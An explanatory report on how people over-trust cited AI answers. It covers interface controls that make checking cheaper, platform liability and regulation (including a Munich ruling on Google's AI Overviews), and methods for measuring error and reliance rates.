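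Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, tested the effect with AI advice. In one experiment, 208 people looked for a perfect letter T among similar shapes while a mock AI drew a box around the shape it had supposedly identified. The AI was right on 50% to 95% of images, depending on the group. Some of its errors were easy to catch because the box was around the wrong shape, so the person only had to look inside it. People caught nearly all of these errors when the AI was often wrong, but significantly fewer when it was right 95% of the time.

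When the AI failed to mark a T, people found it less than 70% of the time, however accurate the AI was. People working without AI found about 74% of the Ts. Even so, participants made fewer mistakes overall as the AI improved, because it gave them more correct answers to accept.

The evidence that people become careless about easy errors is fairly weak. Each person in the 95% group saw only two images with a box around the wrong shape and no T elsewhere. In a follow-up with 587 people and accuracy between 70% and 90%, Matzen and colleagues found only a downward trend that was not statistically significant. The tasks were also image searches, which differ from reading a cited answer.

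People using chatbots seem to follow a similar pattern. One of the academics in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues checked a quotation, found it in the paper, and didn't check the next two. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted a chatbot more were less likely to compare its answer with other sources. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues asked Americans in May 2025 why they did or didn't check. Some had checked at first and stopped as their trust grew, and others said checking defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This would not protect them against a plausible falsehood on an unfamiliar subject.

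### Controls that make checking cheaper

If users skip checks because checking takes too much effort, the natural remedy is to make it easier. A link alone leaves much of the work to the reader. One academic searched a paper for "mind perception theory", a phrase ChatGPT had used, found nothing, and then had to guess that the paper might say only "mind perception". Each of the main interface controls removes a different part of this work.

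| Control | What the user sees | Effort it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Inline link | A link beside the sentence it supports | Searching for a source |
| Passage preview | The cited text, when the pointer is over the link | Opening the page and finding the passage |
| Claim-by-claim display | Each claim next to its evidence | Matching claims to passages |
| Confidence label | A rating of how likely the answer is to be right | Deciding whether to check |
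| Highlighting of doubtful text | Color on the claims most likely to be wrong | Deciding what to check |
| Prompt to answer first | The question, before the AI's answer | Comparing the AI's answer with one's own view |

Previews are probably the simplest improvement on a plain link. Users interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) said short quotations from the source would make checking less work. If a preview cuts the cost of a check from $3 to $0.50, checking is worthwhile again at a 2% error rate. The preview should quote the source directly, because in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), AI-written explanations led people to miss errors.

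The layout of the evidence also matters. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) distinguishes between how visible source details are and how close they are to the claim. A list at the end of an answer is visible but far from the claim. A card that appears when the user hovers is close but hidden until then. A sidebar that lines up each source with its citation is both visible and close, though it takes up space and may distract people who only want the answer.

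Confidence labels and highlighting point users to the claims most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, a checker flags 114 of 1,000 claims, of which 16 are unsupported, and misses four other unsupported claims. If unsupported claims are also false, a flagged claim has a 14% chance of being wrong, so checking it is worth $5.61 and the user should do it. Checking an unflagged claim is worth only $0.18. Highlighting can therefore make checking worthwhile at a 2% overall error rate, but it also gives users good reason to skip the unflagged claims, including the four errors the checker missed.

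Researchers call asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that it reduces overreliance. People have already done the thinking by the time they see the AI's answer, so accepting it no longer saves them that effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which forcing functions also made people reject more correct advice, and people did best with the designs they liked least. The method suits a doctor making a diagnosis better than someone who doesn't know how long grass seed takes to germinate.

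None of these controls guarantees that a check will reveal the error. A preview would expose the wrong germination time but would seem to confirm the false advice about salt. As automatic checkers remove more claims that conflict with their sources, the sources will support a larger share of the remaining errors. If reading the source reveals only 20% of the remaining errors, a check at a 2% error rate is worth $0.20, less than even the $0.50 preview costs. To catch the rest, the user would need a second, independent source, which takes more time.

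### How nine assistants display references

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Hunyuan, Mistral, Perplexity and Qwen in the first week of July 2025. They asked each system 30 questions and examined the 1,517 references the systems returned. All nine put references in the text. Seven responded when the user hovered over a reference, typically with a preview. Six also used a sidebar, five a list at the bottom and two a list at the top.

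So the easiest controls to build were already common in mid-2025. Three assistants also let users highlight text to quote or cite it, but that differs from a product marking its own doubtful claims. Ouyang and Narechania studied only references, so their counts don't show how many products had confidence labels. The companies have since updated their products, so some of the counts have probably changed.

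The number of references varied widely. Claude gave exactly ten every time, while DeepSeek averaged 2.1. More references give the user more evidence, but opening ten pages at $3 each would cost $30, and a check is worth only $8 even at a 20% error rate. Visani Scozzi and colleagues found one response that listed 33 sources but referred to no more than five in its text. They also found that ChatGPT sometimes gave references in the text, sometimes only in a list, and sometimes not at all, so users could not check every response the same way.

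Developers can now show the quoted source text beside each claim, for example with Anthropic's citation service, so users don't have to open a link. This matters because people may ignore even a simple tool if they have to start it themselves. Two of the 16 academics used Gemini, which has a built-in function for double-checking answers, and neither tried it.

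## The view that platforms must limit, label and answer for what their AI says

People who want companies to take most of the responsibility start from the limits of the other two views. Automatic checks pass a false claim if a source supports it, and users skip checks that seem to take more effort than they are worth, so some false answers will reach people who accept them. They argue that because the company chose to show an answer instead of a list of links, it owes its users a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others.

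The company can often check more cheaply, too. Suppose 10,000 people get the same wrong answer about a weedkiller. At $3 a check, they would spend $30,000 verifying it, while the company could pay an expert a few hundred dollars to check it once. The real advantage is smaller, because the system may write a different answer each time and the company doesn't know in advance which ones are wrong. But the company, unlike any user, can decide for everyone which kinds of question its AI answers.

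Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, inside the Edge browser. One asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and assumed a cited page was a reliable health-service site. The student noticed that the site offered training in talking to people in distress, with "thyme" as part of a mnemonic, only when the interviewer asked what the site was about. The student still thought the answer was correct because it sounded logical, then began to wonder. On factual questions, participants trusted citations regardless of the site they linked to, and most felt no need to open them.

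Seymour and colleagues conclude that language models will continue to make errors, and that companies should design for "appropriate skepticism" instead of trust. They suggest a button that runs the same question through an ordinary search engine, and markers on answers that might be wrong. The sample of twenty students is small, and people at a university may trust citations more than others do. Both suggestions also leave users to judge the answers themselves, so the study better supports changing the product than holding the company responsible.

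The case for responsibility is strongest in health. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance injures someone, no record of the answer exists outside the company, the user has no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. Menczer's recommendations range from voluntary measures to regulation. A modest first step would be to hold companies to standards they have already announced, such as the higher bar Google says it sets for health sources. Outsiders currently have no good way to tell how often AI Overviews fall below that bar.

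### Withholding an answer or sending the user elsewhere

The simplest control is to show no AI answer. A program classifies the question before the model writes anything, and if the topic is on the company's list, the search page shows only ordinary results. Google withholds Overviews for reasons of accuracy, such as low confidence, but an accurate answer can still do harm. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews give 'incredibly worrying' prominence to suicide method* that searches about the death of a British television presenter's brother produced AI summaries that prominently displayed details of his suicide. Better grounding would not have helped, because the objection was to showing the details at all.

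A redirect tells users where to find an answer. Before the 2024 US election, for example, OpenAI had ChatGPT send people who asked how to vote to CanIVote.org, a site run by an association of state election officials. Users get the answer from the body that sets the rules, so the model can't give them a wrong deadline.

The obvious objection is that withholding removes true answers along with false ones. If 95% of a system's answers on a topic are right, blocking the topic loses 19 right answers for every wrong one it prevents. That can still be worthwhile. Withholding pays when

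chance the answer is wrong × harm from a wrong answer > chance it is right × its benefit over the next-best source

At a 5% error rate, the harm must be more than 19 times the benefit. If the user can open a good official page instead, a right AI answer saves perhaps $0.50 worth of time, so the company should withhold whenever a wrong one would cost more than $9.50. If the official page is in a language the user reads badly, a right answer might be worth $20, and the threshold rises to $380. (Both figures assume that users believe whatever they read and that the official page is correct.)

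The objection is strong only where a redirect doesn't lead to a clear page. Menczer says the benefits of AI health answers include plain-language explanations, availability at any hour, and access for people with language or literacy barriers. A company that blocks every medical question takes those benefits away from the people with the fewest alternatives.

### Choosing sources and rating them

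A company can also restrict what the model reads, as Google did in a small way after its AI answers included advice to eat rocks. NewsGuard, a US company whose journalists rate news sites, has built a chatbot that uses only sites the company considers reliable. NewsGuard says the chatbot has 41 editorial safeguards, including a source for every fact. According to Pew Research Center, the company also says it will share revenue with the publishers of those sites.

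A short list of approved sites works best for news, where a few hundred outlets cover most of what people ask about. It is much less useful for a topic like grass seed. It also excludes information published only by small or new sites, and readers have no way of noticing the gap.

Source ratings label the sources an answer cites without changing the answer. On May 12, 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its ratings now appear inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The ratings come from NewsGuard's browser extension rather than the chatbots themselves, so only people who install it can see them. The extension costs $4.95 a month after a two-week trial. It places a score out of 100 beside each source that the chatbot cites, with a link to an explanation. When ChatGPT cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, the extension showed a score of 15 and the advice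 to "proceed with maximum caution".

This is not a platform-level control as defined here, because neither OpenAI nor Google applies it to its users. The people who pay for it are probably already suspicious of their sources, so it does the least for more trusting users, who need it most.

A rating applies to a whole site, so it can't identify a false article on a good site. The page about eating rocks was on the website of a geological software company, which a rater would have little reason to mark down. Ratings help more when the publisher is the problem. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of chatbots that cited political sites resembling local newspapers. Readers can't tell who owns such a site from its name, and may not be able to tell from the article.

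Critics worry about the power that ratings give the rater. A low score drives readers away from a site, and would drive away far more if AI companies used the scores to choose their sources. The rater may also have interests of its own. As Novaknown points out, NewsGuard sells labels for the problem that its audits document. Defenders usually reply that NewsGuard publishes its reasons and that its subscribers chose it and can ignore it. That is a good defense of a browser extension, but it would be a poor one if ChatGPT or Gemini applied one company's scores to hundreds of millions of people who had never heard of it. A platform that did so would need several competing raters, or at least a way for sites to appeal.

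British law already limits how Google may favor some sites over others. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) also applies this rule to AI features in search and requires Google to let publishers raise concerns about certain ranking decisions. Google can presumably still prefer accurate sites if it can state what it is measuring.

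### Standing warnings

A standing warning is a fixed notice, such as "AI can make mistakes", that appears beside every answer. Italy has done the most to require one. Its competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, investigated three chatbot companies for saying too little about hallucination. According to ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence*, the authority suspected one of them, China's DeepSeek, of an unfair commercial practice under Italy's Consumer Code.

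On April 30, 2026, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced that it had closed all three cases without finding an infringement, in return for commitments. DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and the Turkish maker of NOVA AI have put permanent warnings in Italian below their chat windows. They also warn users before registration or payment that the output may be unreliable and needs checking. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, while acknowledging that current technology can't prevent them entirely. It agreed to translate its terms, which had been available only in English, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* describes the commitments as binding, with 120 days to comply before possible fines.

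People stop seeing such notices. Even a user who reads one every time learns little from it, because the same notice appears on right and wrong answers. In the earlier example, a wrong answer costs $50, a check reveals 80% of errors and checking costs $3. Suppose a user who reads the notice comes to believe that 5% of answers are wrong instead of 2%. A check is then worth $2, so the user still shouldn't check. If the user comes to believe that 10% are wrong, a check is worth $4 and the user should check every answer, which defeats the purpose of asking an AI. Seymour and colleagues count small-print disclaimers among the measures that treat fallibility as a surface problem.

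The Italian measures are easier to defend as consumer information. Someone deciding whether to pay for a chatbot, or whether to use one for tax advice, needs to be told once, in a language they understand, that it invents things. It is reasonable to require sellers to say so, but the notice does little to help a user catch a particular error three months later. A warning that appeared only on doubtful answers would help more, but the company would first need a checker good enough to identify those answers.

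### Correcting an answer after a complaint

Complaints let a company fix errors that its own systems missed. A case that the Munich Regional Court I decided on May 28, 2026, shows how this can go wrong (LG München I, 2026).

In January 2026, when users typed a Munich publisher's name into Google, it suggested adding the word for "scam". The AI Overviews for that search began by confirming the suspicion, in one case by answering "Yes" and saying the publisher was known for dubious business practices. They then described subscription traps and invoices for phone calls that had never happened. The system had confused the publisher with other companies, and the first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

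The publisher and its subsidiary sent Google a lawyer's letter on February 2, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 still produced much the same text. On February 24 Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included a correction warning readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious companies.

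Google argued that the problem was therefore over, but according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court found that a repetition could not be reliably ruled out with the algorithms in use. Unlike a newspaper, which can delete a false article, a language model writes its answer afresh, so a text that has disappeared may come back in other words.

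Complaints are also hard to prove because the text changes. Google disputed that the Overviews had appeared as described, and the publishers had to rely on emails with copies attached and a printout of one results page. Few people keep such records. The publishers also knew about the false answer and knew it was false, unlike most victims. Someone who salts a lawn on an AI's advice, for example, may blame the weather for the damage.

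In its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA considered requiring a complaints procedure for publishers whose work Google's AI misattributes, but decided against it because Google might have to act on complaints from a material fraction of an index of several billion websites. The CMA considers Google's existing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons useful despite their limitations, and notes that dissatisfied publishers can withdraw their pages. For readers, withdrawal is an odd remedy because it removes the good source and leaves the AI to answer from the others.

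### Which rules bind companies

These pressures differ a great deal in force. The table gives the position on December 5, 2026.

| Measure | Force | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| German injunction, LG München I | Binds Google toward two publishers | Not to repeat specified false claims | Interim; Google has announced an appeal |
| UK publisher requirement, CMA | Binds Google's search service | Reasonable steps toward clear, accurate attribution, and an opt-out for publishers | In force since December 3; page-level opt-out due in March 2027 |
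| UK fair ranking requirement, CMA | Binds Google's search service | Objective, non-discriminatory ranking, including in AI features | Imposed June 17, 2026 |
| Italian commitments, Italian Competition Authority | Bind three chatbot companies | Permanent warnings and clearer information before purchase | Accepted by April 30, 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | For someone a false answer has harmed, a route for complaining to a market authority | Applies in stages |
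| EU Digital Services Act | Binding law | Very large search engines must assess and reduce systemic risks | In force |
| US generative AI profile from NIST, the federal standards institute | Advice | Testing for confident falsehoods and checking of citations | Voluntary |

None of these contains a general rule that an AI answer must be true. The Munich court found that neither EU law decided the case. The AI Act gives injured parties only a right to complain to the authorities, in addition to any remedies under national law. The Digital Services Act protects companies that merely host other people's content, but the court held that this protection did not cover Google because the Overview was Google's own statement. The publishers won under ordinary German civil law, which protects a company's reputation much as it protects a person's. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026)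 describes the theory of liability as far from ordinary, though it considers the falsehood itself ordinary.

### The Munich court's reasoning

German courts had long treated search engines as intermediaries, which have to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The Munich court gave several reasons for treating an Overview differently. The AI summarizes and evaluates the search results in its own words and under its own headings. More importantly, these Overviews contained claims that none of the linked pages made. If Google weren't responsible for such a claim, nobody would be, since the publishers could hardly sue websites that had never made it. People can also manage without Overviews, whereas they need search engines to find their way around the internet.

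Google replied that users could follow the links, and that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but still held Google liable. It compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page. Under German law, a publisher is liable for a self-contained false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the headline. The court added that the Overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link. Google has since repeated, in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), that "people can dig deeper and verify."

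The court also thought Google could check the Overview by comparing it with the pages behind it, without contacting their owners. Groundedness checkers make this comparison. The demand seems fair on these facts, since a claim with no basis in any source is the kind of error these checkers are best at finding. A faithful summary of a false page would be a harder case. Google would still have chosen the words and headings, but the court's main reason would not apply.

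The ruling covers only a small part of the problem. It protects the people and companies that a false answer is about, but most false answers aren't about any particular person or company. The claim that salt spares the grass damages no one's reputation, so the owner of the dead lawn has no remedy under this theory. A company also has no remedy if the answer is true. According to PPC Land, the Munich court put the burden of proof on Google for factual claims that damaged the publishers' reputation. The publishers had to disprove a milder claim, that they worked with a debt collection agency, and failed to do so. PPC Land also describes a September 2025 case in which a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a wrong Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed a surgeon's complaint because the summary turned out not to be false.

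### British and American approaches

The British rules rely more on users to check answers. The CMA wants accurate attribution partly so that readers can do this, which puts the second view into regulation. According to Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes*, companies affected by a breach can enforce the requirement themselves, and PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* (2026) reports that it runs until October 2030. But the requirement covers how Google credits publishers and does little to make the answers accurate.

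The CMA's draft guidance referred to factuality metrics, but the CMA removed the reference after Google objected that publishing them would reveal sensitive information to rivals. The CMA accepted that AI answers can't always be completely accurate, and said it had seen no evidence that Google's were less factual than those of comparable services. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since published figures would settle that question. Google must still explain the steps it takes to ensure and measure factuality.

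The CMA also dropped the idea of identifying sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, partly because of the technical difficulty. The experiments on whether models use the sources they cite suggest the difficulty is real.

The opt-out is meant to strengthen publishers in negotiations with Google, but it could also leave Overviews with weaker sources. Newspapers with careful reporting have the most to bargain with, and they may withdraw without reaching a deal. The effect will depend on how many publishers use the controls, which have been in force for two days.

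In the United States, the most relevant federal guidance is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. NIST's generative AI profile, from July 2024, calls confidently stated false content "confabulation" and suggests that organizations verify the sources and citations in AI output before and after release. American courts have also given more weight to warnings. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 over a false ChatGPT statement about a radio host, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The Munich court noted that the Overviews included no indication that they might be unreliable, so it did not have to decide what effect a warning would have had. A warning may therefore considerably strengthen a company's legal position even if it does little to help readers.

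### Whether liability would suppress good answers

Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) raises the main practical objection, which is that no company can guarantee that every AI answer is correct. Google could remove Overviews from its German site and still have a search engine, but a chatbot company would have no product without its answers. Some chatbot companies might therefore leave any country whose courts follow the Munich ruling. Techdirt also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks liability could make many uses of AI agents unprofitable.

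The court replied that Google had claimed at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but had offered nothing to support the claim. The court also left open whether a company must check an answer only after someone complains. Such a duty would be much less demanding than a duty never to be wrong, and Google already has a complaints form. But the court refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, so a company would sometimes have to investigate a disputed fact.

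Excessive caution is a more likely danger than withdrawal. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaches the injunction, and it earns very little from an answer about a small publisher. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, the cheapest response is to stop the AI from writing anything unfavorable about a business. That would have protected the Munich publishers, but it would also deny an answer to someone asking about one of the real subscription traps that the AI confused with those publishers.

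## How the effect of these controls is measured

Estimating how much misinformation gets through requires measuring both how often the AI's answers are wrong and how often people accept the wrong ones. A company can check its answers without studying users, and a psychologist doesn't need a real product to test how often people accept wrong answers.

### Measuring the answers

The lawn answer from the earlier example contains five claims. Four have citations, and the cited passages support three of those. Suppose a lawn specialist finds everything in the answer correct except the germination time, and lists ten points a good answer should cover, four of which appear in this one.

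| Measure | Calculation | Lawn answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support rate | Supported claims ÷ claims checked against their cited sources | 3 of 4 (75%) | Whether the source is right |
| Citation coverage | Factual claims with a citation ÷ all factual claims | 4 of 5 (80%) | Whether the citation supports the claim |
| Accuracy | Claims that an independent standard confirms ÷ all factual claims | 4 of 5 (80%) | Missing information |
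| Completeness | Required points covered ÷ all required points | 4 of 10 (40%) | False claims added to the right ones |

The earlier support rate was 60% because the checker counted all five claims. Leaving out the uncited claim raises it to 75%, so a company could improve its support rate by removing the links from its weakest claims. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI Overviews on health questions, guards against this by reporting uncited factual claims separately. Completeness is also measured because an answer consisting of one true, well-cited sentence would score 100% on the other three measures.

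Support rates may not be comparable even between audits of the same product. Agnoli and colleagues treated each paragraph or bullet as one statement, and passed it if a page cited for it supported at least half of its factual sentences. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) split each Overview into single facts and compared each fact with every page the Overview cited. The Agnoli method can pass a bullet that contains a false sentence, while the second method can miss a link attached to the wrong sentence because it accepts support from any cited page.

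The single-fact audit also used five labels: clear, vague, ambiguous, incorrect and omitted. It counted "vague" claims as supported. One of these was that the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. The closest evidence was an article giving that time for the 2025 ceremony, so a stricter auditor might have counted the claim as unsupported. The audit also missed some claims entirely. When two people compared 100 Overviews with the extracted facts, they found that the program that splits Overviews into facts had missed about one fact in six, so those facts were never checked.

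Measuring accuracy requires a standard from outside the retrieved pages. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench, a set of health questions from OpenAI for which physicians listed what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. An answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. An answer can score poorly on accuracy without stating anything false. Of the accuracy points that Overviews lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for stated errors.

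The standard is also somewhat uncertain. Agnoli and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1, for the grading. Its agreement with physicians was 0.71, on a score where 1 means perfect agreement, while physicians' agreement with one another was 0.68.

### Correcting for a checker's mistakes

Most audits are too large for people to check by hand, so researchers use a groundedness checker and then correct for its errors. The correction needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it leaves alone. The checker's flags are a mixture of correct ones and false alarms:

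flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the earlier example, the checker had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and it flagged 17% of the 1,000 claims. The true unsupported rate is therefore (0.17 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.7 = 10%.

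Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For the checker in the example, the uncorrected and true rates are equal at 33%. Uncorrected rates can also understate progress. If the company cuts its unsupported rate from 10% to 2%, a fivefold reduction, the flagged rate falls only from 17% to 11.4%, or by about a third.

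Agnoli and colleagues applied the correction to their audit. Their checker classified 47.1% of cited statements as supported, but comparison with human coders showed that it was too strict. It matched the coders on 76.1% of the statements they considered supported (the sensitivity, because the formula here counts supported statements) and 90.9% of those they considered unsupported (the specificity). The corrected support rate is 56.7%.

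The correction made the estimate much less precise. The 95% confidence interval widened from 46% to 48% before the correction to 45% to 69% after it, because the coders had checked only 100 statements. Checking more by hand would narrow it. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, an interval less than 10 points wide can take about 200 hand-labeled examples, even if the judge has graded an unlimited number of answers.

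The correction is unreliable when the checker is poor, because the denominator is then close to zero and magnifies small mistakes. It is also unreliable when unsupported claims are rare. If 2% of claims are unsupported and researchers estimate the specificity at 0.88 when it is really 0.90, the formula gives a rate slightly below zero.

Applying a checker's error rates from one product to another can reverse a comparison between them. Suppose 10% of product A's claims are unsupported and only 5% of product B's. The checker catches 80% of unsupported claims from either product, but it wrongly flags 10% of A's supported claims and 20% of B's, because B paraphrases more. It therefore flags 17% of A's claims and 23% of B's. Auditors who correct both figures with the error rates measured on A will estimate that 19% of B's claims are unsupported, nearly twice A's rate, when the true rate is half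 of A's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with real models on multiple-choice biology questions, where the judges were much better at grading one model's answers than the other's. Auditors can address this by checking some answers from each product by hand.

The hand-checked sample should also match what users see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), which is about rule-breaking content on platforms, warns that the correction goes wrong if the checker does worse on widely seen items. An AI search product has the same problem if its checker does worse on the most common questions.

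If the checker flags nothing, no formula can recover the true error rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge of AI agents that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault and reported none on one set of conversations. The paper concludes that a reported rate of zero from such a judge does not put an upper limit on the true rate. A company that announces that its checker found no unsupported claims should also publish the checker's sensitivity.

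### Measuring what people do

The two basic measures of reliance are

overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

underreliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ right answers shown

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. The missing underreliance results are a problem because any control that persuades people to reject every AI answer, including the correct ones, will reduce overreliance to zero.

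A less extreme case is harder to notice. As an invented example, suppose a product shows 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong, and the company tries two controls.

| Control | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct decisions per 1,000 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 850 | 1.0 |
| Alarming warning on every answer | 30% | 31% | 691 | 1.0 |
| Preview of the cited passage | 30% | 10% | 880 | 1.8 |

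The warning and the preview both halve overreliance. But the warning prevents 30 acceptances of wrong answers at the cost of 189 rejections of right ones, while the preview costs nothing. The last column separates them. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people distinguish a signal from noise:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

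The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle: 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 30% becomes −0.52. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero. With the preview, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.52) = 1.8. With the warning, d′ stays at 1.0, so people have become more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

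*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes overreliance as a standard for accepting answers that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. Even the alarming warning would be worthwhile, despite the suspicion it causes, if accepting a wrong answer did more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. d′ doesn't reflect how harmful each error is, so researchers should report it alongside the two rates.

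The formula also fails at rates of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. Such rates are common in small experiments. In *The Decision to Verify*, for example, each person saw only three right and three wrong answers. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers, so someone who accepts none of three wrong answers gets a rate of 0.5 / 4 = 12.5%. Even with this fix, d′ is a crude measure of any one person when it is based on so few answers.

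Overreliance rates have another weakness, which is that a person may accept a wrong answer because they already believed it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. They calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ times the person began wrong and the AI was right

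relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one ÷ times the person began right and the AI was wrong

In a hypothetical test, an AI gets 20 yes-or-no questions wrong. A person starts with the right answer on ten of them and keeps it on six, so relative self-reliance is 60%. On the other ten, the person starts with the same wrong answer as the AI and keeps it. The person therefore ends with the AI's wrong answer on 14 of the 20 questions, an overreliance rate of 70%, although the AI misled them only four times. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

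People in these experiments often reject good advice. Without explanations from the AI, participants in the Schemmer experiment kept their right answers 72% of the time when the advice was wrong, but switched to right advice only 30% of the time. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in ten sets of decisions on subjects such as skin lesions and faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they resisted 80% of wrong advice and adopted 34% of right advice. A signal detection analysis indicated that they were poor at telling good advice from bad and too reluctant to take advice.

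These ratios suit a doctor reading a scan better than someone using a search engine. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that people can make their own prediction, which makes it possible to calculate the best result they could have reached by combining it with the AI's. A person who asks how long grass seed takes to germinate usually has no prediction. Asking people to make one first also changes the behavior under study, because doing so is itself a control that reduces overreliance. Experiments that use these ratios may therefore understate how readily people accept cited answers in ordinary use.

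### Combining the two sides

The number of false answers that people accept is

answers × share wrong × share of wrong answers that pass the checks × share of those that users accept

Suppose a product gives 100,000 answers, 10% are wrong, automatic checks stop 60% of the wrong ones, and users accept 70% of the wrong answers that get through. Users then accept 100,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 2,800 false answers.

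The company then improves its grounding and adds citations. The error rate halves to 5%, but the citations make answers look more trustworthy, and users now accept 85% of the wrong answers they see. The total falls to 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.85 = 1,700. If the better product attracts twice as many questions, the total rises to 3,400.

| | Before | After | After, with twice the use |
|---|---|---|---|
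| Error rate before checks | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Overreliance rate | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| False answers accepted per 100,000 | 2,800 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| False answers accepted in total | 2,800 | 1,700 | 3,400 |

The error rate can halve even as the overreliance rate rises and more people believe false answers. The error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong, while the overreliance rate is the share of the wrong answers people see that they accept. The number of people who believe false answers also depends on how many questions people ask.

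Overreliance alone could not cancel the benefit of halving the errors. Even if users accepted every wrong answer, they would accept 2,000 per 100,000 questions. If users initially accept 70% of wrong answers, any cut in errors of more than 30% leaves fewer accepted falsehoods per answer, even if they later accept all of them, as long as the checks work as well as before.

Checks may stop a smaller share of errors after grounding improves, because better grounding removes many of the errors that checkers are good at finding and leaves those that a source supports. If the share that the checks stop falls from 60% to 30%, people accept 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.85 = 2,975 false answers, slightly more than before the improvement. A company that multiplies its new error rate by its old catch rate would miss this increase.

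Whether the rise to 3,400 is bad depends on what the new users would have done otherwise. If they would have asked a source from which people accept a false answer 3% of the time, they would have accepted 3,000 falsehoods, for a total of 5,800 with the original 2,800. In that case, the switch has reduced misinformation. If they would not have asked at all, their new use has increased misinformation. The total also counts a wrong germination time and a wrong drug dose equally. A better estimate of harm would weight each accepted error by the loss it causes, though researchers rarely know that loss.

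### What each study design can establish

No common study design measures every term in this calculation.

| Design | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How systems compare on identical questions with known answers | How a live product does on its users' questions |
| Audit of a live product | How often answers were supported or right, for chosen questions and dates | Whether anyone accepted the wrong ones |
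| Laboratory experiment | Whether a control changes how often people accept answers known to be wrong | How people behave when the question and the loss are their own |
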